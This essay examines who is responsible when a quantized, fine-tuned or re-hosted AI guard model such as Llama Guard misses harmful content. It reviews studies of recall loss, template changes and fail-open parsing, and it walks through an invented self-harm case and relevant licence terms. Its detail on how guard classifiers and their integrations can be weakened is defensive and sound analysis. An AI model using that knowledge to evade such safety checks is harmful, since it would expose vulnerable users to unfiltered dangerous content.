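# Who is responsible when a modified AI guard model fails

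## Guard models and the people who change them

A guard model is an AI classifier that checks the messages going into and out of another AI system, such as a chatbot, and labels them as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Companies add guards because a chatbot's own training does not prevent every harmful exchange. Meta, OpenAI and other developers publish guards as files that anyone can download, and third parties then compress, retrain or rename them, or sell access to them. If a guard that several parties have modified or resold misses a dangerous message, it is often unclear who is responsible, partly because no one involved has seen all of the changes.

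### What goes in and what comes out

Meta's Llama Guard is the older of two well-known designs. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes the first version, a language model trained to sort text by a list of harm categories. It handles users' prompts and chatbots' responses as two separate tasks. Software inserts the conversation into a prompt template, a standard block of text that also holds the instructions and the list of categories. Llama Guard 3 has fourteen categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate, self-harm and elections. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the violated categories.

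Llama Guard learns about each category in training, but the wording of the template also affects its behaviour. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says users can adapt the model to their own purposes by replacing the short category names in the template with full descriptions. The template is in effect part of the guard, although it is not in the weights file.

OpenAI took this further with gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no built-in list. The integrator (the party that builds the guard into a product) writes a policy in ordinary language and submits it with the content, and the model returns a conclusion and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to pick out posts about cheating and a review site that screens for fake reviews. A conventional classifier learns a policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so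 changing the policy means retraining the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the integrator can just edit the written policy, but the model takes more time and computing power to run.

Neither guard blocks anything by itself. Each outputs text, and other code has to act on it, for instance by discarding the message and showing a helpline number, or by queuing the conversation for a human reviewer. OpenAI lets developers decide how, if at all, to use its model's conclusions. Small choices in the code that does this can matter a good deal. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *llama guard* describes a typical rule, which treats a message as invalid if the guard's output contains the word "unsafe" and as valid otherwise. An empty or garbled output therefore counts as a pass, so a guard that somebody has damaged badly enough to produce nonsense would let everything through without raising an error.

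Recall and false-alarm rate describe how well a guard works. Suppose 200 messages arrive, 20 of them harmful and 180 harmless. If the guard flags 15 of the harmful messages, its recall is 75 percent. If it also flags 9 of the harmless ones, its false-alarm rate is 5 percent. Both measures are needed because a guard that flagged every message would have perfect recall but be useless.

Even unmodified guard models may miss more harmful content than a newcomer would expect. NVIDIA's model card for Llama Guard 4 (a document published with a model that states its purpose, tests and limits) gives results from Meta's in-house tests on text and images. Recall ranged from 41 to 69 percent depending on the material, and the false-alarm rate from 3 to 11 percent. Even at the highest recall, the unmodified guard missed 31 of every 100 harmful responses, so a single miss is weak evidence that a modifier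 broke something.

### From the developer to the end user

A published guard typically involves six parties. The original developer trains and releases it. A modifier changes it and publishes the result. A repository, such as Hugging Face, stores the files of both versions. A host runs one of the versions on its own servers and sells or gives access to it. An integrator connects the guard to a product, and the end user types into that product, usually without knowing that the guard exists. The expanded edition of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) describes much the same chain for open models in general, with suppliers of data and computing power added at the top. One company can fill several of these roles. The guidance lists Hugging Face, for example, both as a place for sharing files and as a service that runs them. It also recommends Llama Guard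 to developers as a protective tool, but Llama Guard is itself an open model, distributed through the same chain as the models it protects.

Quantization is the most common way to make a guard cheaper to run. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set, and developers usually publish them at 16 bits each. A modifier who quantizes to 4 bits divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale factor for each block, and rounds every weight to one of the sixteen values that 4 bits can express. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, so it takes up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits, which calls for a data-centre processor, and a little over 6 at 4 bits, which a good home computer can handle. The saving matters more for a guard than for most models, because a guard may have to run twice in every exchange, once on the prompt and once on the reply. OpenAI screens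 content with small, fast classifiers before passing any to its internal reasoning guard, and in some launches safety reasoning has still used as much as 16 percent of total computing. But the rounding errors from quantization can change a guard's verdict when a message is close to the line between safe and unsafe.

Fine-tuning means further training on new data. The modifier collects messages, attaches the labels it wants, and adjusts the guard's weights until its verdicts move towards those labels. People do this to cover another language, enforce their own policies, or reduce false alarms that annoy customers. Another reason is performance, since OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Guards are also made this way. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard is a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models. The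 basic procedure does not protect the guard's performance on harms that the new examples leave out.

Re-hosting can mean copying the files to another page of a repository or running them as a service. DeepInfra, for example, offers Meta's guard as a service on its page *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which reproduces text from Meta's model card. The customer sends text and receives a verdict, and needs no special hardware. The host chooses the copy of the weights, the number format, the software and the prompt template, and can change the guard's behaviour considerably through these choices without changing any weights.

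The original developers want people to modify their guard models. In its 2023 paper, Meta encourages researchers to develop and adapt the weights. ROOST, an organization for open safety tools, was OpenAI's partner in the release of its model. In ROOST's announcement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, says everyone should be able to "study, modify and reuse" such tools. Someone who modifies a model within the terms of its licence is therefore doing what the developer encouraged, which makes it harder to treat the modification as a wrong in itself.

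### An invented case

The following companies and events are fictional. A, an AI developer, publishes a guard model that covers self-harm among other categories. Its model card reports the recall and false-alarm rate that A measured on the 16-bit file with A's own prompt template. B converts the file to 4 bits and posts the result on a repository with A's model card unchanged. C, a host, downloads B's file and sells access to it, using its own prompt template in place of A's. D runs a chat service and sends its users' messages to C for checking. A user writes a message about self-harm. C's server returns "safe", D's chatbot answers as though nothing were wrong, and the user comes to harm.

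Each of the four can truthfully describe its own part in a way that sounds harmless. A tested a different file. B changed only the number format, C changed only the template, and D bought a safety service from a company that offered one.

Someone with access to both model files and both templates could help find the cause by running the same message four times. A's file with A's template would show whether the original guard catches the message. B's file with A's template would isolate the effect of the 4-bit conversion, and A's file with C's template would isolate the effect of the template. B's file with C's template would reproduce the incident. If the first run comes back "safe", the original guard would have missed the message too, and A's published recall already implies some misses. If only the last run comes back "safe", the failure required both changes. In that case, B would not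 have found the fault by testing with A's template, and C would have found it only by testing the exact combination it was selling.

The guard's verdict on a single borderline message can change for trivial reasons, so showing that B or C made the guard worse in general would require repeating this experiment on hundreds of labelled messages. Outsiders would also lack some of the material they need to run it. A's and B's files are public, but C may treat its template as a trade secret, and only C and D received the message.

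### Explaining, paying and repairing

Calling someone responsible for the user's injury can mean that they must explain it, that they must pay compensation for it, or that they can repair the fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, writers often conflate responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must compensate whom hides other useful parts of the idea, above all answerability.

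Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, follow the political scientist Mark Bovens and treat accountability as an arrangement between an actor, who explains its conduct, and a forum, such as a regulator or a court, which considers the explanation and may impose consequences. In the invented case, no single actor could give a full explanation. A knows how it trained and tested the guard, B knows the conversion method, C knows the template, and D has the conversation.

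The party that pays for a failure may differ from the party that knew about it and the party at fault. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out that a society may hold an actor accountable because it can afford to pay, or because of its place in a hierarchy, even if it did not directly cause the harm. If B is a student with a free account, a judgment against B would do the injured user little good, even if the conversion was clearly at fault.

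C and D are best placed to fix the problem. C can restore A's template within the hour, and D can add a second guard or suspend the service. B can delete its file, but C already has a copy. A can do little more than publish an improved guard and ask people to switch. ROOST describes the release of gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". It means this as a promise to users that they won't lose the tool, but the same permanence prevents a developer who discovers a dangerous defect from recalling the copies.

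*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who has a stake in AI supply chains, argues that few standards and thin record-keeping along the chain make it difficult to trace where a failure occurred and to find the party with the power to remedy it. Each participant can plausibly blame another. Someone in the invented case could prevent the next failure right away, but only after learning that the fault is theirs to fix.

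### Many hands

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of "many hands". In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and named this problem as one of four barriers to restoring it. On the account of blame she used, a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and what they did was faulty. When many people contribute, the most visible cause of a mishap may be far from the point where someone made the decisive choice. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which this happens: a company makes software without any one person deciding everything; separate teams, some of them outside the company, write separate modules; finished systems depend on other systems; and hardware adds faults of its own.

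Machine learning complicates this further, because the component a team takes over may be a trained model that many people have already worked on. Cooper and colleagues think tracing a harm back through these layers of work is still a technical challenge that people can meet. The four-run experiment supports their view, at least where the files and templates survive.

Another of Nissenbaum's barriers, the habit of excusing errors as inevitable "bugs", applies all too easily to guards. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent, whose developers can call any particular mistake an expected one. The developer of a guard with a recall of 69 percent can excuse far more mistakes this way. B and C can use the same excuse, since each can attribute the missed message to the error rate on A's card. To rebut it, someone has to show that the error rate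 of the guard as D used it was worse than the rate stated on the card.

Nissenbaum mostly had in mind people inside one organization, or a vendor assembling parts into a product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this no longer describes AI. In what they call an algorithmic supply chain, several organizations help make, deploy and run a system. Each controls its own part, and data flowing between them produces the result. A bias in one service turns up in every application that relies on it, and statistical guarantees that hold for a component may fail once someone combines it with others. Providers also disclaim liability in their contracts for whatever happens through the use of their services.

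Their most useful idea here is the "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but little beyond that. *Position is Power* (2025) finds the same pattern in the hidden instructions that companies give to chatbots, where each organization in a chain sees only the instructions it added. Similarly, D would not see C's template.

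Some of the analysis needs adjusting for guards that anyone can download. Cobbe and colleagues concentrate on cloud services, where the provider keeps the model on its own machines and is far more powerful than its customers. C fits that description, but A gave up control on the day of release and has no contract with B, C or D. In the invented case, the horizon cuts off D's view and, worse, D doesn't realize it. If D follows the trail back to B's page, it finds A's model card there, with A's name and test results. D then believes it has seen all the way to the original developer, and has no reason to suspect the two changes in between.

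### What engineers feel answerable for

Fieldwork is needed to learn whether the people in such chains see the gaps as theirs to close. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, recruited through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals from other participants. The group included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one identified as men. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and Widder and Nafus drew their themes from transcripts and running memos.

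Almost everyone acknowledged that AI could do harm but considered dealing with it someone else's job. A researcher near the top of the chain, who worked on a general method for improving models, saw no cause for concern beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant drew a comparison with building pipe-making machines for a customer who turns the pipe into gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun". In the middle of the chain, an engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing components declined full responsibility for the underlying framework because others had written it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible. Further down, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers. He distrusted Facebook but continued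 to use its platform, on which his product depended.

Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that each team can ignore how the other parts work. Modularity is good engineering, but it also teaches people that whatever lies outside their module is somebody else's concern. Widder and Nafus found that even people at the bottom of the chain passed responsibility on, though they had hardly anyone left to pass it to. B's reasoning in the invented case ("I only changed the number format") resembles the reasoning in their transcripts.

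Participants did sometimes think and act beyond their own module. They worried about their own and their employers' reputations, thought about harm when they had particular customers in mind, and felt awkward when friends asked what their software was for. One team had removed parts of its toolkit that would have made it too easy to turn face detection into face recognition, though it knew a determined user could rebuild them. Reputation may work badly for modified guards, however, because the copied card still names A even though B made the changes.

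A sample of 27 people, recruited partly by referral, cannot show how common these attitudes are, and what people say about responsibility is an imperfect guide to what they do. Widder and Nafus list job titles ranging from machine learning engineer to system integrator and project manager, but they do not mention anyone who republishes other people's models in smaller formats, so extending their findings to B is a plausible guess.

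Later work has mostly built on the study and done little to test it. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, counts modularity and the supply-chain metaphor among four common barriers to responsible practice. *No One to Blame* (2026) cites the interviews in a framework of conditions that make accountability unattainable within and between companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, found that supply chains had received relatively little attention. It predicts that the problem will grow as companies assemble more of their systems from outside parts.

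Widder and Nafus offer three ways forward, which differ in how much modularity they would keep. The most modest is a model card that travels with the model, with each party adding what it knows. B would have had to write "converted to 4 bits, not retested", which would have given C and D some warning. But the people they interviewed tended to regard such documents as low-status paperwork, and teams often left them to contractors. A stronger version backs the cards with contracts and has customers question their suppliers, as buyers of physical goods routinely do. That could work between C and D, who have a contract, but A and B have only a licence. The most radical proposal is to give up modular development and build each system together with the people it will affect. This would remove the problem by ending the trade in reusable guards, but smaller services that cannot afford to build their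 own would probably end up with none.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing legal responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, while the regulated business that uses the AI remains primarily responsible. Under that test, D would bear the most responsibility if it is such a business, with C close behind because C chose both the file and the template and could have tested them together. B's share is harder to determine because it depends largely on how much the 4-bit conversion reduced recall, which B never measured.

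## What quantization, fine-tuning and re-hosting do to a guard model

Researchers have tested many compressed and retrained chatbots but few guard models, and some of the tests on guards are weak. Careful quantization seems to reduce a guard's recall only slightly on average. Fine-tuning or a change of template may do far more damage.

### Quantization

Rounding errors matter most on borderline messages. A guard like Llama Guard scores every possible next word, and normally either "safe" or "unsafe" scores highest. Suppose "unsafe" leads "safe" by 0.2, which gives "unsafe" a probability of 55 percent. Rounding the weights shifts both scores a little. If the shift reduces the lead by 0.3, the probability falls to 47.5 percent and the verdict becomes "safe". If the lead were 5, the same shift would not change the verdict.

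The most direct test comes from Red Hat AI, part of the software company Red Hat, which compared Llama Guard 4 with its own compressed 4-bit version on 39 sets of test messages and published the results on the compressed version's model card. Average recall fell from 57.1 to 56.3 percent, so the compressed guard missed less than one extra message in every hundred harmful ones. Recall fell on 28 sets, rose on eight, and stayed the same on three.

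Some losses were larger than the average. On a set of stereotyped statements, recall fell from 41.9 to 37.0 percent, and on four sets of hateful messages it fell by 1.5 to 2.2 points. The card has no separate score for self-harm, the category that matters in the invented case, so a reader can't tell whether performance on it got worse.

The card also leaves out false-alarm rates, but it gives recall and F1, a score that combines recall with precision, so one can work out the precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful). On XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound alarming, precision rises from about 90 to 91 percent while recall falls from 78.0 to 76.5 percent. On OpenAI's moderation set, precision rises from about 70 to 71 percent while recall falls from 78.7 to 78.0 percent. These changes are tiny, but they suggest that compression made the guard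 slightly more lenient rather than simply worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

Red Hat AI was testing its own product, and its result applies to its own quantization method. It used GPTQ, which runs sample text through the model and picks the roundings that change its outputs least. It gave every 128 weights their own scale factor and left the final output layer uncompressed. B might have used a cruder method. Still, 4-bit quantization doesn't necessarily ruin a guard model. Meta's 4-bit version of Llama Guard 3-1B, its smallest guard model, takes up about 440 megabytes and has a higher F1 score and fewer false alarms in English than the uncompressed 1B model.

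Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) are more pessimistic about quantization in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. They wrote 100 attack prompts, ten for each of ten security risks listed by OWASP, a software security organization. Llama Guard 3-8B flagged 33 of them, and its 8-bit version flagged 28. They conclude that quantization "appears to be a poor strategy" for security.

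A gap of five prompts is too small to support this. Both versions were tested on the same prompts, so the right comparison is prompt by prompt. The case most favourable to Shahin and Alsmadi is that the 8-bit version lost five detections and gained none, but five changes would all go the same way by chance one time in sixteen. If the two results had come from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.33 × 0.67/100 + 0.28 × 0.72/100), or about 6.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap itself.

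The set-up has problems too. Shahin and Alsmadi asked every model "is this prompt safe or not?" instead of using the template Meta trained Llama Guard on. Several of the ten risks, such as data poisoning, are not among Llama Guard's categories. All the prompts were attacks, so a model that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100. They also report that the 8-billion-parameter guard took up 4.89 gigabytes at 16 bits, though it should need about 16 gigabytes.

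Tests on general chatbots show that quantization's effect on safety depends heavily on the method. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) applied five quantization methods to three chatbots of 7 to 8 billion weights. One method, SmoothQuant, rounds both the weights and the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing text, with the weights rounded to 8 bits. Under SmoothQuant, Gemma-7B's share of safe answers to harmful English requests fell from 92.9 percent to zero because it consistently produced invalid or irrelevant text. The same method barely affected Llama (83.3 to 82.2 percent) or Qwen (87.1 to 88.4 percent). Al Hakim and colleagues attribute Gemma's collapse to spikes in its intermediate numbers. A spike widens the range that the rounding scale must cover so much that ordinary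 values are rounded to only a few distinct levels. Two other 8-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), kept results close to the original for all three models.

Losses tended to be larger outside English. With GPTQ, Llama's share of safe answers fell by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page, Meta trained Llama Guard 3 for eight languages, so someone who compresses it and tests the copy only in English could miss much of the damage.

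Al Hakim and colleagues also propose a remedy. They measure how strongly each weight affects the model's behaviour on harmful prompts and on stereotypes, keep the most important weights at 16 bits, and round only the rest. Llama's share of safe answers in Arabic was 31.9 percent before rounding, 24.7 percent after ordinary 4-bit rounding with a method called AWQ, and 89.1 percent with the remedy. But in these tests they kept 60 percent of the weights at 16 bits. The average was therefore 11.2 bits per weight, which saves 30 percent of the memory instead of 75 and would be too small a saving for many people who quantize.

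Modifiers usually check a compressed model's general quality, but that doesn't show whether the model is still safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compares quality and safety scores across 51 combinations of model and quantization setting. In each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the model that best kept its accuracy on a set of medical questions at 4 bits also had the largest fall in refusals of harmful medical requests. A guard outputs only labels, so its quality and safety are harder to separate, but a modifier can make a similar mistake by testing only on an easy set. Recall for Red Hat AI's guard rose from 97 to 98 percent on SimpleSafetyTests after compression, so someone who looked only at that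 set would have concluded that compression improved the guard.

### Fine-tuning

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming result on guards. They trained IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion weights), the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard (7 billion) and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, making three passes through the examples. None of this material was meant to weaken the guards. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort the outputs into refusals, compliance and "ambiguous" text. The table shows the share of outputs that counted as refusals, including results with a repair they propose.

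| Guard | Original | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Llama Guard's refusals went up. Hossain and colleagues still count it as partly degraded, on the strength of measurements inside the model.

A guard model turns each message into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its original training pushes the lists for harmful and harmless messages apart. Hossain and colleagues argue that a guard concentrates this separation in a few directions because it only sorts messages. Further training on unrelated material can then overwrite those directions, since the new task doesn't require the guard to preserve them. Hossain and colleagues measured the separation as the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless message, divided by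 the spread within the two groups. After the further training, it fell from 0.68 to 0 in Granite Guardian and from 0.62 to 0.47 in Llama Guard.

WildGuard fits less well, because its separation score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while its refusals fell. Hossain and colleagues suggest that training here damaged the later step that turns the separation into a verdict. They may be right, but three models provide little data for testing two different explanations.

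Granite Guardian's figures also look a little suspicious. The distance, the separation score and two measures of similarity to the original were all 0.00, as they would be if the model were producing only zeros internally. It would be surprising for fewer than 200 small updates to do that much damage, and a numerical fault in a single training run could produce the same figures. Repeating the run with different random settings would help to show whether the fine-tuning or a fault was responsible.

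With 20 prompts, each one accounts for five percentage points. Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none is far too large to be chance. The evidence is weaker for WildGuard's fall from seven to one, because a gap that size would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time if the two samples were independent. Llama Guard's rise from one to three is very little evidence of a real change.

The scoring is a more basic problem because it looks for refusals, and a guard isn't supposed to refuse anything. A working Llama Guard answers a harmful prompt with "unsafe" and a category code, which a keyword search for refusals would probably not count. The keywords put 90 percent of the unmodified Llama Guard's outputs in the ambiguous class. The figures in the table, including its 5 percent, therefore don't measure recall.

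Keyword searches are unreliable even on chatbots, which do refuse. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, had two people label 100 responses from small chatbots. On the harmful prompts, a typical keyword search found 33 percent of the refusals the two people identified, while WildGuard, used as a judge, found 95 percent. The sample deliberately included 20 responses that the search was known to misclassify. Among the other responses, the search found 60 percent of the refusals.

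Abbas and colleagues also work out when such errors matter. The measured change equals the true change plus the change in the instrument's error. If a keyword search makes the same errors before and after a modification, it can make a real effect look smaller, but it can't create one or reverse its direction. If the modification changes how the model phrases things, the search's error rate also changes, and the result looks like a change in safety. Alpaca consists of conversational answers to instructions, so training on it is likely to change a guard's phrasing. Llama Guard may have seemed to refuse more often afterwards because it had started to answer like a chatbot.

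In another test, which did not use the keywords, Hossain and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge WildGuard's outputs on four public sets of attack prompts. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2 to 17.1 percent after fine-tuning. This is better evidence that the training did some harm, but an attack normally counts as successful when a model writes something harmful, and a guard in use only has to write a label.

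The training data also limits what can be concluded from the result. Somebody who wants a guard for a medical chat service would train it on labelled medical messages in the guard's own template, which would train it to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Alpaca doesn't include that task. Hossain and colleagues also trained 4-bit copies of the guards, without testing a compressed guard that had not been fine-tuned for comparison. The experiment is a good reason to retest any fine-tuned guard, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary fine-tuning breaks one.

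Their repair adds a penalty to the training. The modifier first runs the original guard on 80 prompts, half of them harmful, and finds the 32 directions in each chosen layer that matter most for telling the two halves apart. Training then minimizes

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty grows with the square of how far the activations have moved along those directions. More active directions count for more, and λ increases when the new task pulls against the old separation. Granite Guardian kept a refusal rate of 75 percent under this scheme, and attacks on WildGuard succeeded only 3.6 percent of the time, less often than on the original. The protection depends on the prompts that the modifier picks, however. Attacks on WildGuard about physical harm had never succeeded before, and after the repair one in ten did. Hossain and colleagues blame this on too few prompts about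 physical harm among the 80. All the repair requires is a copy of the original guard, a few dozen labelled prompts and some extra computing, so most people who can fine-tune a guard could also afford to protect it.

### Re-hosting

The chat template is the most obvious of a host's choices that can change a guard model's verdicts. According to Mozilla.ai's page *WildGuard*, WildGuard uses its own block of instructions instead of an ordinary chat template. Mozilla.ai's software therefore has to pass the text through unchanged, and it can't run WildGuard through llamafile, one of the systems it otherwise supports. A less careful host might use the same chat format for every model. WildGuard would then receive text in a format it wasn't trained on, and would probably still return a verdict.

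*Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested general chatbots as moderators, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Each chatbot answered with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag". On one test, swapping the two letters raised Gemma-2-9B's misses from 6 to 46 percent and cut its false alarms from 26 to 4 percent. Rewording the policy hardly affected Gemma on the same test, but it cut Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on XSTest from 97 to 49 percent. A dedicated guard trained on a single template may be steadier with that template but may do worse with any other. In the invented case, C could have checked for this with an afternoon's testing.

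Some guard models use templates with no place for a custom policy. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that WildGuard, one of these models, does significantly worse on tests with custom policies. If a host ran WildGuard and let customers enter their own rules, those rules would have little reliable effect.

Hosts can also set a threshold and flag every message whose probability of being "unsafe" is above it. The borderline message described earlier, which quantization moved from 55 to 47.5 percent, would be flagged at a threshold of 40 percent but not at 50. A guard can rank messages by danger well and still give poor verdicts at a fixed threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard ranked messages best on average among the guards compared, but its verdicts on two sets of prompts were worse than a rival's. A host that switches to a compressed file and keeps the old threshold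 may therefore lose recall that a small adjustment would restore. Integrators can't make that adjustment if they receive only a yes or no, as they do from Mozilla.ai's software for both Llama Guard and WildGuard.

The software that runs the model can also affect its verdicts. Red Hat AI obtained its scores for Llama Guard 4 with bug fixes that version 0.15.0 of vLLM, a popular program for running models, did not yet include. A host using the unpatched version might get different verdicts from the same weights. Hosts can also compress the model's working memory of the text it has read, which saves space without altering the weights. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image guard that became slightly less accurate when its developers compressed this memory to 4 bits.

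Batching means processing several customers' messages together to save time. Abbas and colleagues found that under LLM.int8(), the answers of small chatbots depended on which other items were in the batch. In each of six models, rearranging the batch changed between 57 and 119 percent as many answers as quantization did. A common 4-bit format, NF4, did not have this problem. If guards behave the same way, C's verdict on a borderline message could depend on what other customers' users were sending at the same time.

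Finally, the code that reads the guard's output has to handle output that makes no sense, which damaged models do produce. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a general model lost accuracy at 2 bits mostly because the software could not read its answers, although at 4 bits it gave almost as many readable answers as at 8. After fine-tuning, all of Granite Guardian's outputs on the 20 harmful prompts fell into the ambiguous class.

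Mozilla.ai's code for Llama Guard lets a message pass when the output is garbled, which engineers call failing open. Its code for WildGuard, in the same library, fails closed, meaning that it rejects the message if it can't find the verdict it needs. It also records a parsing failure. If a guard has a recall of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and a modification makes a random tenth of its outputs unreadable, failing open lowers recall to 63 percent and the false-alarm rate to 4.5 percent. Failing closed raises them to 73 and 14.5 percent. If every output is unreadable, code that fails closed blocks every message.

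Failing closed is easier to notice than failing open, because users complain that the service has stopped answering. When a guard fails open, it wrongly blocks fewer messages, so the service seems to run better. But failing closed is not always safer, because a service for people in distress could do serious harm if it suddenly rejected every message. Counting unreadable outputs and alerting an engineer when they increase would help under either rule.

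### Tracing a failure to a change

Investigators can trace a miss by running the original guard on the same message, as in the four runs described for the invented case. The input must match exactly, including any earlier turns of the conversation that the guard saw. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guards on messages reworded to keep the same meaning. Rewording flipped Llama Guard 3-8B's label 83 percent of the time for messages in the uncertain middle range and 50 percent of the time for messages it had confidently called unsafe. The round percentages suggest that both groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but investigators clearly need D's log rather than a complainant's recollection of what the user typed. With a method like LLM.int8(), they should also repeat the run in different batches and report how often the verdict changes.

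To measure how much a modification harmed the guard in general, suppose investigators run both versions on 1,000 labelled harmful messages. The original has a recall of 85 percent and the derivative 70 percent, although a copied model card would still advertise 85. The original misses 150 messages and the derivative misses 300. If the derivative misses everything that the original missed, the results look like this:

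| | Derivative flags | Derivative misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| Original misses | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The change caused half of the derivative's misses, and the original would have made the other half too. If D has lost the log of a particular incident, one half is also the best available estimate of the chance that the original would have caught the message, provided the test messages resemble it.

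With these recalls, at least half of the derivative's misses trace to the modification. The share can be higher because a modification usually changes some verdicts in each direction, so the derivative may catch a few messages that the original missed. If it catches 50 of them, the two versions share only 100 misses, and the other 200 of the derivative's 300 misses trace to the change. Abbas and colleagues' results suggest that changes in both directions are common. When they quantized the small chatbot Gemma-3-1B to 4 bits, the share of harmful prompts that it failed to refuse rose by only 6.2 points, but its response changed on 17.7 percent of the prompts. The chatbot therefore stopped refusing about 12 percent of them and started refusing about 6 percent, so comparing only the overall rates before and after quantization would have missed about half of the new failures.

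Investigators can separate B's contribution from C's by running the same 1,000 messages through all four combinations of file and template. Suppose A's file with A's template catches 850, B's file with A's template 830, A's file with C's template 800, and B's file with C's template 700. The conversion alone loses 20 detections and the template alone loses 50, but together they lose 150. The remaining 80 are lost only when both changes are present, and these counts don't determine how to divide them between B and C.

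Investigators should also run harmless messages, and they need more messages to detect smaller effects. A fall from 85 to 70 percent is unmistakable with 1,000 messages. A fall of 0.8 points, which Red Hat AI measured, would take about 30,000 harmful messages per version to reach twice its standard error if each version were tested on a separate sample. If investigators run the same messages through both versions and the results differ on one in twenty, about 3,000 are enough.

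## What licences require of those who modify and redistribute

In the invented case, B's duty to tell anyone about the 4-bit conversion depends on A's licence for the guard. Meta's Llama licences would not require B to disclose it. Apache 2.0, a general software licence that OpenAI uses for gpt-oss-safeguard, would require B to mark the files as changed, but not to describe the change. None of these licences requires anyone to test a derivative (a model made by changing another model's weights or number format).

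| | Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 licences | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a modifier pass on the licence? | Yes | Yes |
| Must a modifier mark changed files? | No | Yes |
| Must a modifier describe or test the change? | No | No |
| Does a host that shares no files have to name the source of the model? | Yes | No |
| Must a modifier cover claims against the original developer? | Yes, if they relate to its use or distribution of the model | Only if they result from extra promises it made |

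### Meta's terms

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers Llama Guard 3-1B. It lets people copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.2 came out need separate permission. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), which covers Llama Guard 4, has the same section numbers and differs in little more than the version number and web addresses.

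Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related page. The same duties apply to a company that offers a product or service containing the model, even if it doesn't release the files. Copies of Meta's own materials must also include a text file with a copyright notice. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* counts a mention of Llama in the first few sentences of an "about" page as prominent, but not a mention on the last page of a four-page article. Customers can learn from these notices that the product contains Meta's model, but not that somebody has changed it.

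The licence also incorporates a list of forbidden uses, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). This comes closer to a duty of disclosure by requiring licensees (the people who accept the licence) to tell end users about "any known dangers" of their AI system. The word "known" weakens the requirement considerably. A modifier who measured a derivative's recall and found a 15-point fall would have something to disclose, but one who never ran the test could plausibly claim to know of no danger. The policy also forbids intentionally removing safety measures, which might apply to someone who retrained a guard to let dangerous requests through but wouldn't cover a careless conversion.

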